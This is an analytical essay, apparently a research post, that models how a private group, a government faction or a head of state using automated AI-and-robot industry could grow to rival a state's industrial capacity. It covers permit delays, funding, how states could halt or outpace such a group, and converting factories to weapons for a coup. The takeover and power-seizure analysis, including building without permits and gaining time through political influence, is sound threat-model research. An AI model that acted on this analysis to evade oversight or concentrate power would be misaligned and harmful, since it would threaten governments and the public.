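Texas had been one of the easiest places in the country to build a data centre. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection before they approved any more. The same day, the grid operator ERCOT postponed its first group study and stopped approving the start-up of data centres and crypto mines of 75 megawatts or more. The study also covered other large power users, so a factory that needed it had to wait too, although the governor's order was about data centres. Ten days before the order, most applicants had posted security of $50,000 per megawatt to take part in the study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

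The audit covered each project's financing, power and water use, and effects on its neighbours, and developers had to disclose who owned and controlled the project. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests the order might not cover sites that generate all their own power, or those in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region.

On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that some construction permits still went through, so the agency suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws.

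The permit pause ended in mid-November, before she took office. SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, although some reports said the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's audit reports were due on 10 December, and regulators planned to discuss them a week later. By the end of November the grid pause had lasted nearly four months, and an industry that doubles yearly would grow by about a quarter in that time.

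### What a year of waiting costs

The lag formula, g = a·exp(−g·t), applies to permit delays as well as construction delays, since equipment waiting for a permit produces nothing. In the earlier case, a is 0.8 and construction delays new equipment by half a year, so the industry doubles every 1.17 years. The table shows how much that industry would grow in ten years if permits added a further delay.

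| Permit delay | Doublings if the delay comes once | Growth | Doublings if every new site has the delay | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 380-fold | 8.6 | 380-fold |
| 1 year | 7.7 | 210-fold | 6.1 | 69-fold |
| 2 years | 6.9 | 120-fold | 4.9 | 30-fold |
| 3 years | 6.0 | 64-fold | 4.2 | 18-fold |

If one permit covers all later expansion, each year of waiting eliminates a little under one doubling. If every new site needs its own permit, the first year of delay eliminates about 2.5 doublings over the decade, the second another 1.2 and the third another 0.7. The additional loss shrinks because the industry is already growing more slowly.

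Under current rules, expanding a factory usually means waiting for approval again, though a second approval on a known site is probably quicker than the first. Teslarati reports that the expansion of Tesla's Shanghai car plant needed its own environmental assessment. The US grid operator PJM would record each large customer's present demand and study any increase above it.

A builder can avoid most of the repeated delay by applying years ahead and building on approved sites in the meantime, so that its equipment need not stand idle. The last two columns assume instead that it has already committed the equipment when the wait begins. If the wait is three years and capacity doubles every year, the builder would have to apply today for eight times its present capacity.

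Applying for enough grid capacity to cover future growth is expensive and conspicuous. If the owner of a 100-megawatt factory in Texas reserved enough power for five doublings, or 3,200 megawatts, it would have to post $160 million at $50,000 per megawatt. Under the state's proposed standard contract, the minimum bill would depend on the peak demand reserved, and ERCOT could reassign the capacity in some circumstances.

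### Whether the delays will shrink

Permits and grid connections could get faster. Officials in Shanghai who wanted a factory tried to cut approval time by two-thirds, and the grid operator PJM plans to halve the time its studies take. AI could draft an environmental assessment in hours, model the emissions and answer a regulator's questions overnight. Binder's faster growth estimates assume that AI removes all regulatory delay.

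Writing applications is only part of the wait, though. If AI made them nearly free, regulators would probably receive many more of them, as American utilities already do from developers who apply in several places at once. Reviewers would need AI too, and the authority to rely on it. When Texas officials lost control of their permits in October, they went back to paper. Opponents could also use AI lawyers, which could make challenges like the one against Hinds County's solar farm even cheaper to bring. Courts have their own timetables, and AI can't speed up year-long wildlife studies.

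Political support can also disappear. Abbott courted data centres before he paused them, and voters then chose a candidate who promised a longer pause. Even projects backed by big technology companies face local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*).

Approvals could take only a few months where a government consistently supports a factory. Elsewhere, a delay of a year or more at each new site seems a better assumption, even with very good AI. Opposition may also grow as the industry builds more sites and affects more people.

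### Building without permission

An industry that doubles every year would gain one doubling by skipping a permit that takes a year. xAI gained time this way in Memphis, but it had the support of local officials. Without that support, a builder risks an order to stop work, daily fines and, in many places, an order to demolish the building at its own expense. If the builder ignores such an order, a court can seize its equipment and bank accounts to recover what it owes. Lenders and insurers may also refuse to deal with a site that has no permits.

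Disconnecting a factory is quicker than any of these. A utility can refuse to connect an unapproved factory, or stop supplying one that breaks its contract. Tesla's water supplier briefly cut off the Grünheide site in 2020 over an unpaid bill. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* describes a Texas law that lets the grid operator cut power to data centres in emergencies. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, not to punish missing permits, but the operator will need a way to switch off a particular large customer. A factory with its own generators can't lose power this way, though the authorities can still block its fuel deliveries or close the site.

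These risks increase as a private industry grows, because a company with 30 unpermitted factories could lose all of them to a single court order.

A state has more ways around these obstacles than a private builder does. It can exempt its own projects, force landowners to sell, and change the law if a court rules against it, and it controls the police who would enforce a stop order. It can also halt private builders quickly, as Texas did in a day. A faction inside a government has only some of these powers. It can sign permits, but courts and other levels of government can overrule it. For example, the Justice Department has so far failed to end the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI.

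A group with a workshop can rent an industrial unit that is already zoned and connected to power. A 300-kilowatt workshop could double seven times and still use less than the 50 megawatts at which FERC would call it a large load, though it would outgrow the building and need ordinary local permits much sooner. A very rich firm would fall under the large-load rules with its first big factory, and every later site would depend on officials who could change their minds.

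## From a small seed to the capacity of a state

A group that wants to match a state's industry has to keep finding workers, parts, metal, power and permits until its equipment has doubled enough times. A $1 billion seed must double 12.4 times (log₂ 5,400) to reach $5.4 trillion, the usual figure for American manufacturing, which would take 12.4 years at one doubling a year. Starting with $10 billion would save 3.3 years, while halving the doubling time would save 6.2.

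### What $5.4 trillion covers

The $5.4 trillion comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that measures the country's output and capital. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the agency's accounts, gives $5.46 trillion for 2022 and $5.68 trillion for 2023. The agency's director explains that these fixed assets include intellectual property, such as software and research, as well as factories and machines (Arora, 2026). Chemical companies, including drug makers, hold $1.6 trillion of the 2023 total, more than the makers of machinery, vehicles, aircraft, ships and metals combined. Drug research is probably a large part of that $1.6 trillion.

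The equipment of all private American businesses was worth $8.6 trillion in 2022, according to another BEA series, *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. If manufacturers' $5.4 trillion were equipment alone, they would own over three-fifths of that total, which includes lorries, airliners and office computers. The $5.4 trillion therefore probably covers other assets too. A group building factories wouldn't need to reproduce drug research, so its real target may be nearer half the official figure, which would take only one fewer doubling to reach.

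A group might also aim lower. NIST's *What does the U.S. Produce and How does that Compare* puts the value added by American manufacturing at $2.9 trillion in 2025. Britain and France each have roughly a tenth of that, so $540 billion of assets is a fair stand-in for a mid-sized country's industry. For a large arms industry, the nearest American category is "other transportation equipment", which is mostly aircraft, missiles and ships. It had $237 billion of private assets in 2023. That figure includes plants that make civilian airliners, but excludes military electronics, ammunition and government-owned arsenals. It is small partly because the category needs little equipment for what it makes, which NIST puts at $190 billion of value added in 2025.

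### Doublings and years

The last four columns give the years needed at each doubling time.

| Target | Seed | Doublings | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing, $5.4 trillion | $10 million | 19.0 | 38 | 19 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| | $1 billion | 12.4 | 25 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| | $100 billion | 5.8 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Mid-sized country's industry, $540 billion | $10 million | 15.7 | 31 | 15.7 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
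| | $1 billion | 9.1 | 18 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| | $100 billion | 2.4 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Large arms industry, $237 billion | $10 million | 14.5 | 29 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| | $1 billion | 7.9 | 16 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| | $100 billion | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

To match US manufacturing within ten years, the industry would have to double about every 6 months from a $10 million seed, every 10 months from $1 billion and every 21 months from $100 billion. Most estimates of the doubling time for a whole automated economy are around a year. An industry starting with $100 billion could therefore absorb some delays, one starting with $1 billion could not, and one starting with $10 million would need methods well beyond today's.

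The table understates how long small seeds would take because it assumes that they grow as fast as large ones, which can afford full-sized plants. The target also grows. American manufacturing assets rose 3.9% between 2022 and 2023, and if they kept rising at that rate, a $1 billion seed that doubled every year would need 13.1 years instead of 12.4. Some of that rise was inflation, which would also raise the value of the group's own equipment.

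### Adding money from outside

A group with an income can keep buying equipment while its industry grows. If it starts with K₀, grows at a rate g and receives F dollars a year from outside, its stock after t years is

K(t) = K₀·exp(gt) + (F/g)(exp(gt) − 1)

Over many years, investing a steady F dollars a year has about the same effect as adding F/g dollars to the seed on the first day, where g is the industry's continuous annual growth rate. If the industry doubles every year, g is 0.693, so investing $10 billion a year is equivalent to adding about $14 billion to the seed. The table shows how long a $1 billion seed would take to grow to $5.4 trillion.

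| Outside money a year | Doubling in 2 years | Doubling in 1 year | Doubling in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 years | 12.4 years | 6.2 years |
| $1 billion | 20.9 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| $10 billion | 15.0 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| $100 billion | 8.6 | 5.3 | 3.1 |

Money helps most when the industry reproduces slowly. An income of $100 billion a year saves about 16 years if the industry doubles every two years, but only three years if it doubles every six months. With two-year doubling, the group would spend about $860 billion in total, roughly a sixth of the target.

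Binder applied the same model to a whole economy, starting with no seed. Suppose the economy needs v dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly output, and investors divert a share s of GDP. The new sector's output matches the old economy's when

t = (1/g)·ln(1 + gv/s)

Binder finds that diverting 13% of GDP to an autonomous sector doubles the economy in about five years, and diverting 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. He treats 13% as a rough ceiling because Americans already spend that share of GDP on structures, equipment and housing, and the rest of the economy makes things an autonomous sector couldn't use. Diverting 130 times less adds only about seven years, because the smaller investment needs about seven more doublings to catch up.

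In today's money, 0.1% of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, which a very large company could afford. Binder's target is also much larger than manufacturing alone. A group that started with no seed and invested $30 billion a year would have $5.4 trillion of equipment after seven years, assuming a one-year doubling time.

The equation assumes that suppliers can deliver whatever the money would buy at ordinary prices, but there is a limit to how fast they can expand. Private investment in American factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, then slipped to $219 billion in 2025, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment*. The rise was equivalent to doubling about every two years, though some of it was inflation. If a group spent $100 billion a year, half of it on buildings, it would take up almost a quarter of the country's factory construction. Builders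 would raise their prices, so the last row of the table is optimistic, at least for the first few years.

### Would growth speed up?

A small group's prospects look much better if growth accelerates. Forethought raises the possibility that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in size. In that case, a $1 billion seed that started by doubling every year would reach $5.4 trillion in about 5.7 years, compared with 12.4 years if its growth rate stayed constant.

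The same pattern would bring a $10 million seed to that size in 5.9 years, only about three months later than the $1 billion seed. Such a small difference is a good reason to distrust the assumption. By the end, the industry grown from the smaller seed would be doubling every six days, although concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. If construction and delivery kept the doubling time from falling below six months, the $1 billion seed would take 7.7 years and the $10 million seed would take 11 years.

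The case for acceleration rests on learning curves, which show how costs fall as total production grows. If equipment costs half as much, an industry can grow about twice as fast. Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings of total production it takes to halve the cost. The estimates for farming, chips and the aggregate economy come from Bloom and colleagues (2020), the one for robots from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data, and the rest from Nagy and colleagues (2013). The last column shows how long a $1 billion seed would take to reach $5.4 trillion if all its equipment followed that curve. The seed at first doubles once a year, and its growth rate doubles each time the cost halves.

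| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Years to $5.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 2.0–11.2 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 2.0–4.8 |
| Energy | 2–10 | 3.9–11.2 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 3.9–8.1 |
| Farming | 2–10 | 3.9–11.2 |
| Aggregate economy | 3 | 5.7 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robots | 1 | 2.0 |

Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. Solar panels fall within that range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, or a little over two doublings of capacity for each halving of the price.

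But solar panels became cheap because the whole world was making them. Costs on a learning curve fall as cumulative production grows, and the world has been making steel, motors and machine tools for over a century. A new group would add little to that total until it was enormous. Suppose the world's past production of industrial equipment came to only $5.4 trillion, which is certainly far too low, and costs halved with every three doublings of it. When the group's industry reached $500 billion, it would have added less than a tenth to that total and cut costs by about 3%. With this learning, it would reach $5.4 trillion in 12.0 years instead of 12.4.

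New products are different, because the world has little experience of making them. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so a group that made another 100,000 would more than double the world's experience and might make its robots much cheaper. But robots are only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Even if they were free, the factories, furnaces and power plants that make up most of the investment would cost about the same.

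Research could speed up growth without any increase in production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI researchers could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, and uses 1.25% a year as the normal growth in productivity. A century at that rate makes an economy about 3.5 times as productive. If that gain arrived evenly over ten years and raised the industry's growth rate in proportion, the $1 billion seed would need 7.5 years instead of 12.4. This is a better argument for acceleration than learning curves, since it applies to old industries as well as new ones. But it assumes that factories adopt better processes as quickly as researchers invent them, and someone still has to build and test a new furnace. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to vary widely between fields, with mathematics and simulation moving faster than anything that needs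 slow experiments. Discoveries would help a group catch up with a state only if the group could keep them, or the AI that made them, to itself.

### Who could pay without investors

Banks and shareholders ask how their money will be used. A group that wanted to avoid their questions would have to fund the buildup with its own wealth, its company's revenue or what its AI could earn.

Founders' wealth is mostly shares. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* described a planned sale of new OpenAI shares. At that valuation, someone who owned a tenth of such a company would have $140 billion on paper, but would need to find buyers for the shares to fund factories. Selling a large stake takes time, tends to lower the price and attracts attention. If the owner sold a tenth of the holding, the $14 billion would have to double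 8.6 times to match American manufacturing.

Company revenue is larger and comes in every year. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relied on one. Nobody has audited either figure. Both are annualised, which usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so a company may never collect that much in a year.

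AI companies also have to pay for computing and staff before they can build anything else. If a company with $70 billion of revenue put a tenth of it each year into an industry that doubled yearly, the industry would take 9.1 years to reach $5.4 trillion with no other seed. If the company put in half, it would take 6.8 years. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, which suggests that its revenue doesn't cover its existing plans, let alone a second industry.

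The big established technology companies invest far more. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026) reports combined plans that average about $180 billion per company. These plans are not audited spending, and most of the money is for data centres, but they show that a single company can spend $100 billion on buildings and equipment within a year. A founder who controls most of the votes might be able to redirect some of this money, but all four companies publish accounts, and shareholders and regulators would see a change on that scale.

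People who own no AI company could also make money by selling AI's work. In Shulman's example, a $30,000 chip does work worth $100 an hour. About 1,140 such chips, costing $34 million, would earn $1 billion a year if they ran continuously. But anyone with $34 million could do the same, and competition would push the price down. At $2 an hour, the same chips would earn $20 million a year, before electricity costs. High earnings would last only for a group that had better AI than its competitors, or many more chips. A small group that rented its AI and chips would have to share its earnings with the owners, who could do the work themselves.

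### Which small groups could reach state scale

Permits and construction lower all these estimates, because everything the group builds or buys after the start has to wait before it can work. The next table uses the earlier case in which working equipment makes 80% of its own value in new equipment each year and construction takes half a year. A group that starts with nothing under construction grows more slowly than an established industry, which always has new plants about to open. With a year's wait for permits at every site, the group would grow 42-fold in ten years, while an industry already growing steadily would grow 69-fold.

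| Group and money | Period | No permit delay | 1 year at every site | 2 years at every site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, $10 million | 10 years | $2.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Rich firm, $1 billion | 10 years | $290 billion | $42 billion | $16 billion |
| Rich firm, $1 billion and $10 billion a year | 10 years | $4.0 trillion | $560 billion | $210 billion |
| Rich firm, $100 billion | 10 years | $29 trillion | $4.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
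| Government faction, $30 billion a year | 4 years | $270 billion | $90 billion | $45 billion |

A group that starts with a workshop would not come close to a state's industrial capacity within a decade. Even with no permit delay, it would end up with about as much equipment as a few large factories. To reach the size of a large arms industry, it would have to double its equipment every eight months for ten years while buying nearly all its hard-to-make parts from outside. If it found a rich backer to pay for faster growth, it would face the same scrutiny as a rich firm.

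With a $1 billion seed and $10 billion a year, a very rich firm could match a mid-sized country's industry in a decade, even if every new site waited a year for permits. Matching American manufacturing would take a seed of something like $100 billion, plus either waits of less than a year or about $30 billion a year in further spending to make up for the delay.

These results assume that AI and robots can do practically all the work from the first day. If robots became capable only five years into the decade, the firm would have half the time, and a $1 billion seed with $10 billion a year would fall far short of a mid-sized country's industry. The results also assume that the firm reinvests everything and that its suppliers keep selling to it.

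A government faction would need only a few percent of the American defence budget to spend $30 billion a year, and it might avoid the permit delays if it could approve its own sites. In theory, it could then match the large arms industry within a four-year term. But a legislature would have to approve the money every year, and because the faction wouldn't own the factories, it would need a way to keep control of them after a change of government.

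The firm has more time, but most of its growth would come late. If its equipment doubled in value every year and ended up worth $5.4 trillion, it would have been worth about $675 billion three years earlier, already more than a mid-sized country's industry.

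## When states automate too

A private industry that doubled every year would still need many years to match a state's. In that time, a government that saw robots building factories could automate its own industry, which would then start doubling too. The outcome would depend on how far ahead the private group was when the state began, and whether it could keep growing faster.

### How large a head start a private group needs

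Suppose a private industry has size S, a state's industry has size T, and each doubles every D years once robots run it. If the private industry starts h years earlier, it has grown to S × 2^(h/D) by the time the state begins. After that both grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them never changes. The private side therefore draws level only if it does so before the state starts, which requires

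h ≥ D × log₂(T/S)

A group starting with $10 billion needs about nine doublings (log₂ 540) to match the $5.4 trillion of American manufacturing. It needs a lead of about nine years if industry doubles every year, and four and a half if it doubles every six months.

Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, which is true of two countries that start out equal. A group that starts with $10 billion and leads by two years has $40 billion when the state begins, less than 1% of American manufacturing. To match the state with a two-year lead, the group would have to start with a quarter of the state's industry, or $1.35 trillion.

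The formula assumes that the state's whole industry can start doubling at once, which favours the state. Binder expects electricity generation, for example, to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If the state's industry doubled twice in those six years while the private group's doubled six times, the group would gain four doublings, and the lead it needs would fall from nine years to five. But Binder also expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the early years. A private group would be buying in the same market, so its growth would probably slow too.

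The state could also build a new automated sector from nothing, as in Binder's model, where investors divert a share of GDP every year. If the group does the same on a smaller scale, it stays ahead permanently only if its lead is at least D × log₂(the state's yearly investment/the group's), where D is the doubling time. The table assumes that D is one year.

| Share of US GDP the state invests | Dollars a year | Lead needed if the group invests $10 billion a year | Lead needed if it invests $100 billion a year |
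|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, Binder's rough ceiling | $3.9 trillion | 8.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 1% | $300 billion | 4.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.1% | $30 billion | 1.6 years | None |

A group that had invested $10 billion a year for four years would own about $216 billion of equipment when the state began. A state investing 1% of GDP would overtake it about a year later if suppliers could fill the state's orders, but a state investing 0.1% would never catch up.

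### What a lasting speed advantage would have to be

A group with no head start could still catch up if it always grew faster. If the private industry doubles every P years and the state's every D years, the group closes the gap in t years when

1/P = 1/D + log₂(T/S)/t

The table shows the private doubling time needed to match American manufacturing if the state's industry also starts now and doubles every year.

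| Private seed | To draw level in 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.3 months | 3.4 months | 5.4 months |
| $10 billion | 3.0 months | 4.3 months | 6.3 months |
| $100 billion | 4.1 months | 5.6 months | 7.6 months |

The last column is probably physically out of reach. After ten yearly doublings, American manufacturing would have $5.5 quadrillion of equipment. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the whole world's productive equipment and buildings at about $400 trillion, a fourteenth of that. Copper and many other materials would run short long before then, so a group would have to overtake the state within a few years.

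Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. If a state's economy grew at that rate, a private industry that started with $10 billion, reinvested everything and doubled every year would still take about 23 years to catch up.

Better machines would help more, but construction delays would reduce the advantage. Suppose the private group's machines produce new equipment twice as fast as the state's (1.6 times their own value a year, compared with 0.8). With no delays, the $10 billion seed catches up in about 8 years. If new equipment on both sides takes half a year to come into use, catching up takes 16 years, and if the delay is two years, it takes 38.

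The state can also copy the group's better machines. Binder's calculation treats industrial countries as having broadly similar manufacturing processes, and a government can buy the robots that a group sells and take them apart. A group could keep its designs secret by selling nothing, but it would lose the income that pays for its imported parts.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could become almost the whole world economy without attacking anyone. Its argument assumes that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Output follows

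Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The larger Y₀ is, the sooner the denominator approaches zero and output shoots up. A country that starts out larger therefore pulls further and further ahead, until it produces over 99% of the world's output.

If growth depended on size in this way, a private group's industry a 540th as large as the state's would at first grow a 540th as fast. The head-start formula assumes equal growth rates, so it favors the group, although the group could avoid much of the slowdown by buying improved machines from everyone else.

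One objection Forethought considers is that countries trade, so an economy also grows by drawing on its partners. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the countries producing the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

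No country makes everything it needs, either. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, but a leading country that could double its output in a year or less might accept that loss for lasting dominance. It could also withdraw from trade gradually.

The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers. The first self-replicating robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from the United States and its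 allies extending their export controls on AI chips, but it might also come from a small group that had already taken over a government.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying would be much slower than that, because once AI systems do all the sensitive work, no human employees are left to leak secrets or spy. The commenter argues that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough lead in AI ("Years definitely, months maybe") and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Avoiding such interference is far harder for a private group, because its opponents include the government of the country it operates in, which can cut off its electricity, close its sites or freeze its bank accounts without using an army.

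Forethought also applies the argument to a single company. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might keep for months or years by buying up most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to own more physical equipment than everyone else combined. If it bought $1 trillion of equipment and had nine months before rivals caught up, the equipment would have to double every month to pass $400 trillion (nine doublings multiply it by 512). At Forethought's estimate of about a year per doubling, the same growth would take nearly nine years. Forethought called this outcome unlikely but surprisingly plausible. It later said the outcome had become more plausible, because the company's AI might by then be well beyond human level and able to speed up the doubling.

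Matching one state is much easier. A company starting with $1 trillion of factories would need only 2.4 doublings to match American manufacturing, which would take two and a half years at the slower rate. But few companies could assemble that much, and any that did would be noticed.

A company can withhold sales that would help its rivals more easily than a country can. Its managers can identify those sales and refuse them, whereas an American government would have to stop thousands of competing firms from selling. But Forethought's leading country has a strong position in trade because its partners need it more than it needs them, and the opposite is true of a group with less than 1% of industry.

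### Which states would build fastest

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought paper, predicts that countries such as China and Saudi Arabia will play a larger part once AI progress depends on building chip factories, mines and power plants. They can expand industry quickly because they have a strong industrial base, permissive rules or both. Authoritarian governments may also be able to make their people save more. A Forethought podcast raises the possibility that they lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one. Binder found no reliable Chinese data for his model, but in a comment on his first part he said he would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour, which robots would replace.

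The podcast also suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from Forethought's observation elsewhere that countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. The claim seems too strong for countries that trade. The American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, or three doublings, but American technology is nowhere near 90 years ahead. The claim would be more reasonable for rivals that had cut each other off, since each would have to do its own research.

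A lead in one area might also make up for a lag in another. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, announced a podcast episode on whether American dominance in rocket launches could offset China pulling ahead on Earth. Forethought argues that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent.

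A private group therefore competes with other governments as well as its own. If its own state is slow to automate, China or another state may not be, and whichever state automates first will be buying the same gearboxes, magnets and machine tools as the group.

### How states could respond in time

Binder thinks governments could not agree to hold back for long. If the United States gave up automated industry and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to stop every other country from building or importing the robots, and a country that allowed them would be much richer within a few years. Moorhouse's interview with him also covers how competition makes low growth unstable. If he is right, a private group is unlikely to get nine years in which no state automates.

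States also begin with far more robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total, compared with about 68,000 in the European Union and 34,000 in the United States. China had about two million in use. A group with 10,000 robots would have to double its stock 7.6 times to reach that number. Most of China's robots are arms that repeat programmed movements, but better AI could let many of them do a wider range of work. Government funding is less impressive. In 2025 China announced a fund meant to raise about a trillion yuan over 20 years for AI, robotics and other new technologies, or only about $7 billion a year.

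Emergency powers can move much larger resources. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents make companies fill government orders first, though Congress has to renew most of its powers periodically. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators, and the company, which had already begun preparing, delivered 30,000 by the end of August. China's 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities. In the European Union, an emergency law that took effect in May 2026 lets the Commission ask companies to give priority to orders for critical goods, but they can decline. National governments can go further, as in France, where a 2023 law lets the government make arms companies put military orders first.

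War shows how fast a state can move when it uses such powers fully. According to the economist Best, American munitions output in 1944 was 140 times its 1935–39 level, while Germany's was 7 times its own. Total American output nearly doubled over the same period, even though almost 12 million people left the workforce for the armed forces. Most of the 140-fold rise therefore came from converting existing resources to arms production, starting from a very low level. A private group can't do this, because it has no large civilian economy to convert.

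A state also doesn't need to outbuild the group if it can slow the group's growth. A tax that took half of a private industry's new equipment would at least double its doubling time. A government can also freeze construction, refuse export licences, or take over the factories and add everything the group has built to the state's industry. Binder mentions that in 2026 the American government put temporary export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Texas took one day to halt approvals of large data centres. Even at one doubling a month, an industry would grow by only about a quarter in ten days.

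Seizure is legally harder. President Truman took over most of the American steel industry in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he needed authority from Congress. A company could expect similar protection from the courts, at least until Congress passed a law authorizing the seizure.

### Why they might be too slow

Building a rival industry takes a state years of competent administration, even though it can stop a factory with one order. Juhász and Lane (2024), in *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy*, argue that government failure isn't inevitable, but is more likely when governments attempt policies they lack the capacity to carry out. Running an economy that doubles every year would test any government. In August 2023 the Pentagon set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years, but by the deadline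 it had reportedly fielded only hundreds. If the economy doubles every year, a government that takes two years to order robots misses two doublings before the first one arrives.

The state might also depend on the group for its AI. If one firm had the only AI that could run factories well, it could sell the government a weaker version or nothing at all. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that AI companies share their most capable systems with several independent organisations. A monopoly would still have to last a long time to add much to a firm's industry. If rivals caught up after two years, a firm whose industry doubled yearly would have gained only two doublings. The risk is much larger if the firm already owns a substantial part of national industry or if the AI makes doublings much faster.

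Political influence could give a company more time than secrecy. In Forethought's company scenario, the firm lobbies hard, fights antitrust cases in court and makes the government too reliant on its services to disrupt them. Binder's argument about competition could help such a firm. If officials believed that slowing their largest robot maker would give China the lead, they might leave it alone for several more doublings. xAI's experience in Memphis and Southaven shows how this could begin. Officials accepted its turbines and the Justice Department took its side in court, though the company has not used that support to challenge the state.

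These delays don't matter if the small group is the state's own leadership. A head of state who wanted to keep power would not have to build industry to match the state's, because officials and contractors already run the state's industry on the government's behalf. Binder compares a fully automated country to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore people they don't need as taxpayers or soldiers. Forethought is most worried about AI systems that replace soldiers and civil servants and obey one person. It proposes, among other safeguards, that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A head of state could weaken such rules while in office, and Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces could not intervene.

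## Civilian factories, conversion to weapons and what outsiders would see

Unlike a head of state, who already commands an army, a company would have to make one from whatever it had built. It could grow openly, because making robots and drones is legal. In Forethought's company scenario, the chief executive turns to weapons only "when challenged". Forethought also thinks many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they found themselves able to. Investigators may therefore find no plot during the buildup, because nobody has planned one yet.

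### What converts quickly and what doesn't

Civilian and military machines share airframes, vehicles, motors, batteries and cameras, and similar assembly lines can make both. A factory staffed by general-purpose robots would probably switch products faster than an ordinary one, because a software update could retrain all the robots at once.

The difference between civilian and military products can be small. In the war in Ukraine, both armies have flown camera drones designed for photographers. DJI, the Chinese firm that made most of them, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but resellers kept supplying the front. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* describes semiautonomous drones that use AI for navigation and targeting, and ground robots that carry supplies and retrieve casualties.

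Munitions were much harder to expand. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, and it delivered about half of them on time. Making explosives requires specialised plants and trained staff, which a robot factory lacks. Armed forces also need radio links that work under jamming, long testing, and a doctrine, meaning a shared understanding of how units fight, move and resupply together. AI could write a doctrine quickly, but only trials would show whether it worked. Even a capable manufacturer can take years to change products. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and didn't reach its target of about one aircraft an hour until 1944.

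These gaps would matter less in a coup than in a war, because a coup needs a much smaller force. The speed of conversion may also matter less than it seems. In an industry that doubles every year, the robots already at work equal about 17 months of current production. A further month of output from converted factories would add only about 6% to that total, so the larger question is who controls the existing robots.

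### The robot makers' pledge

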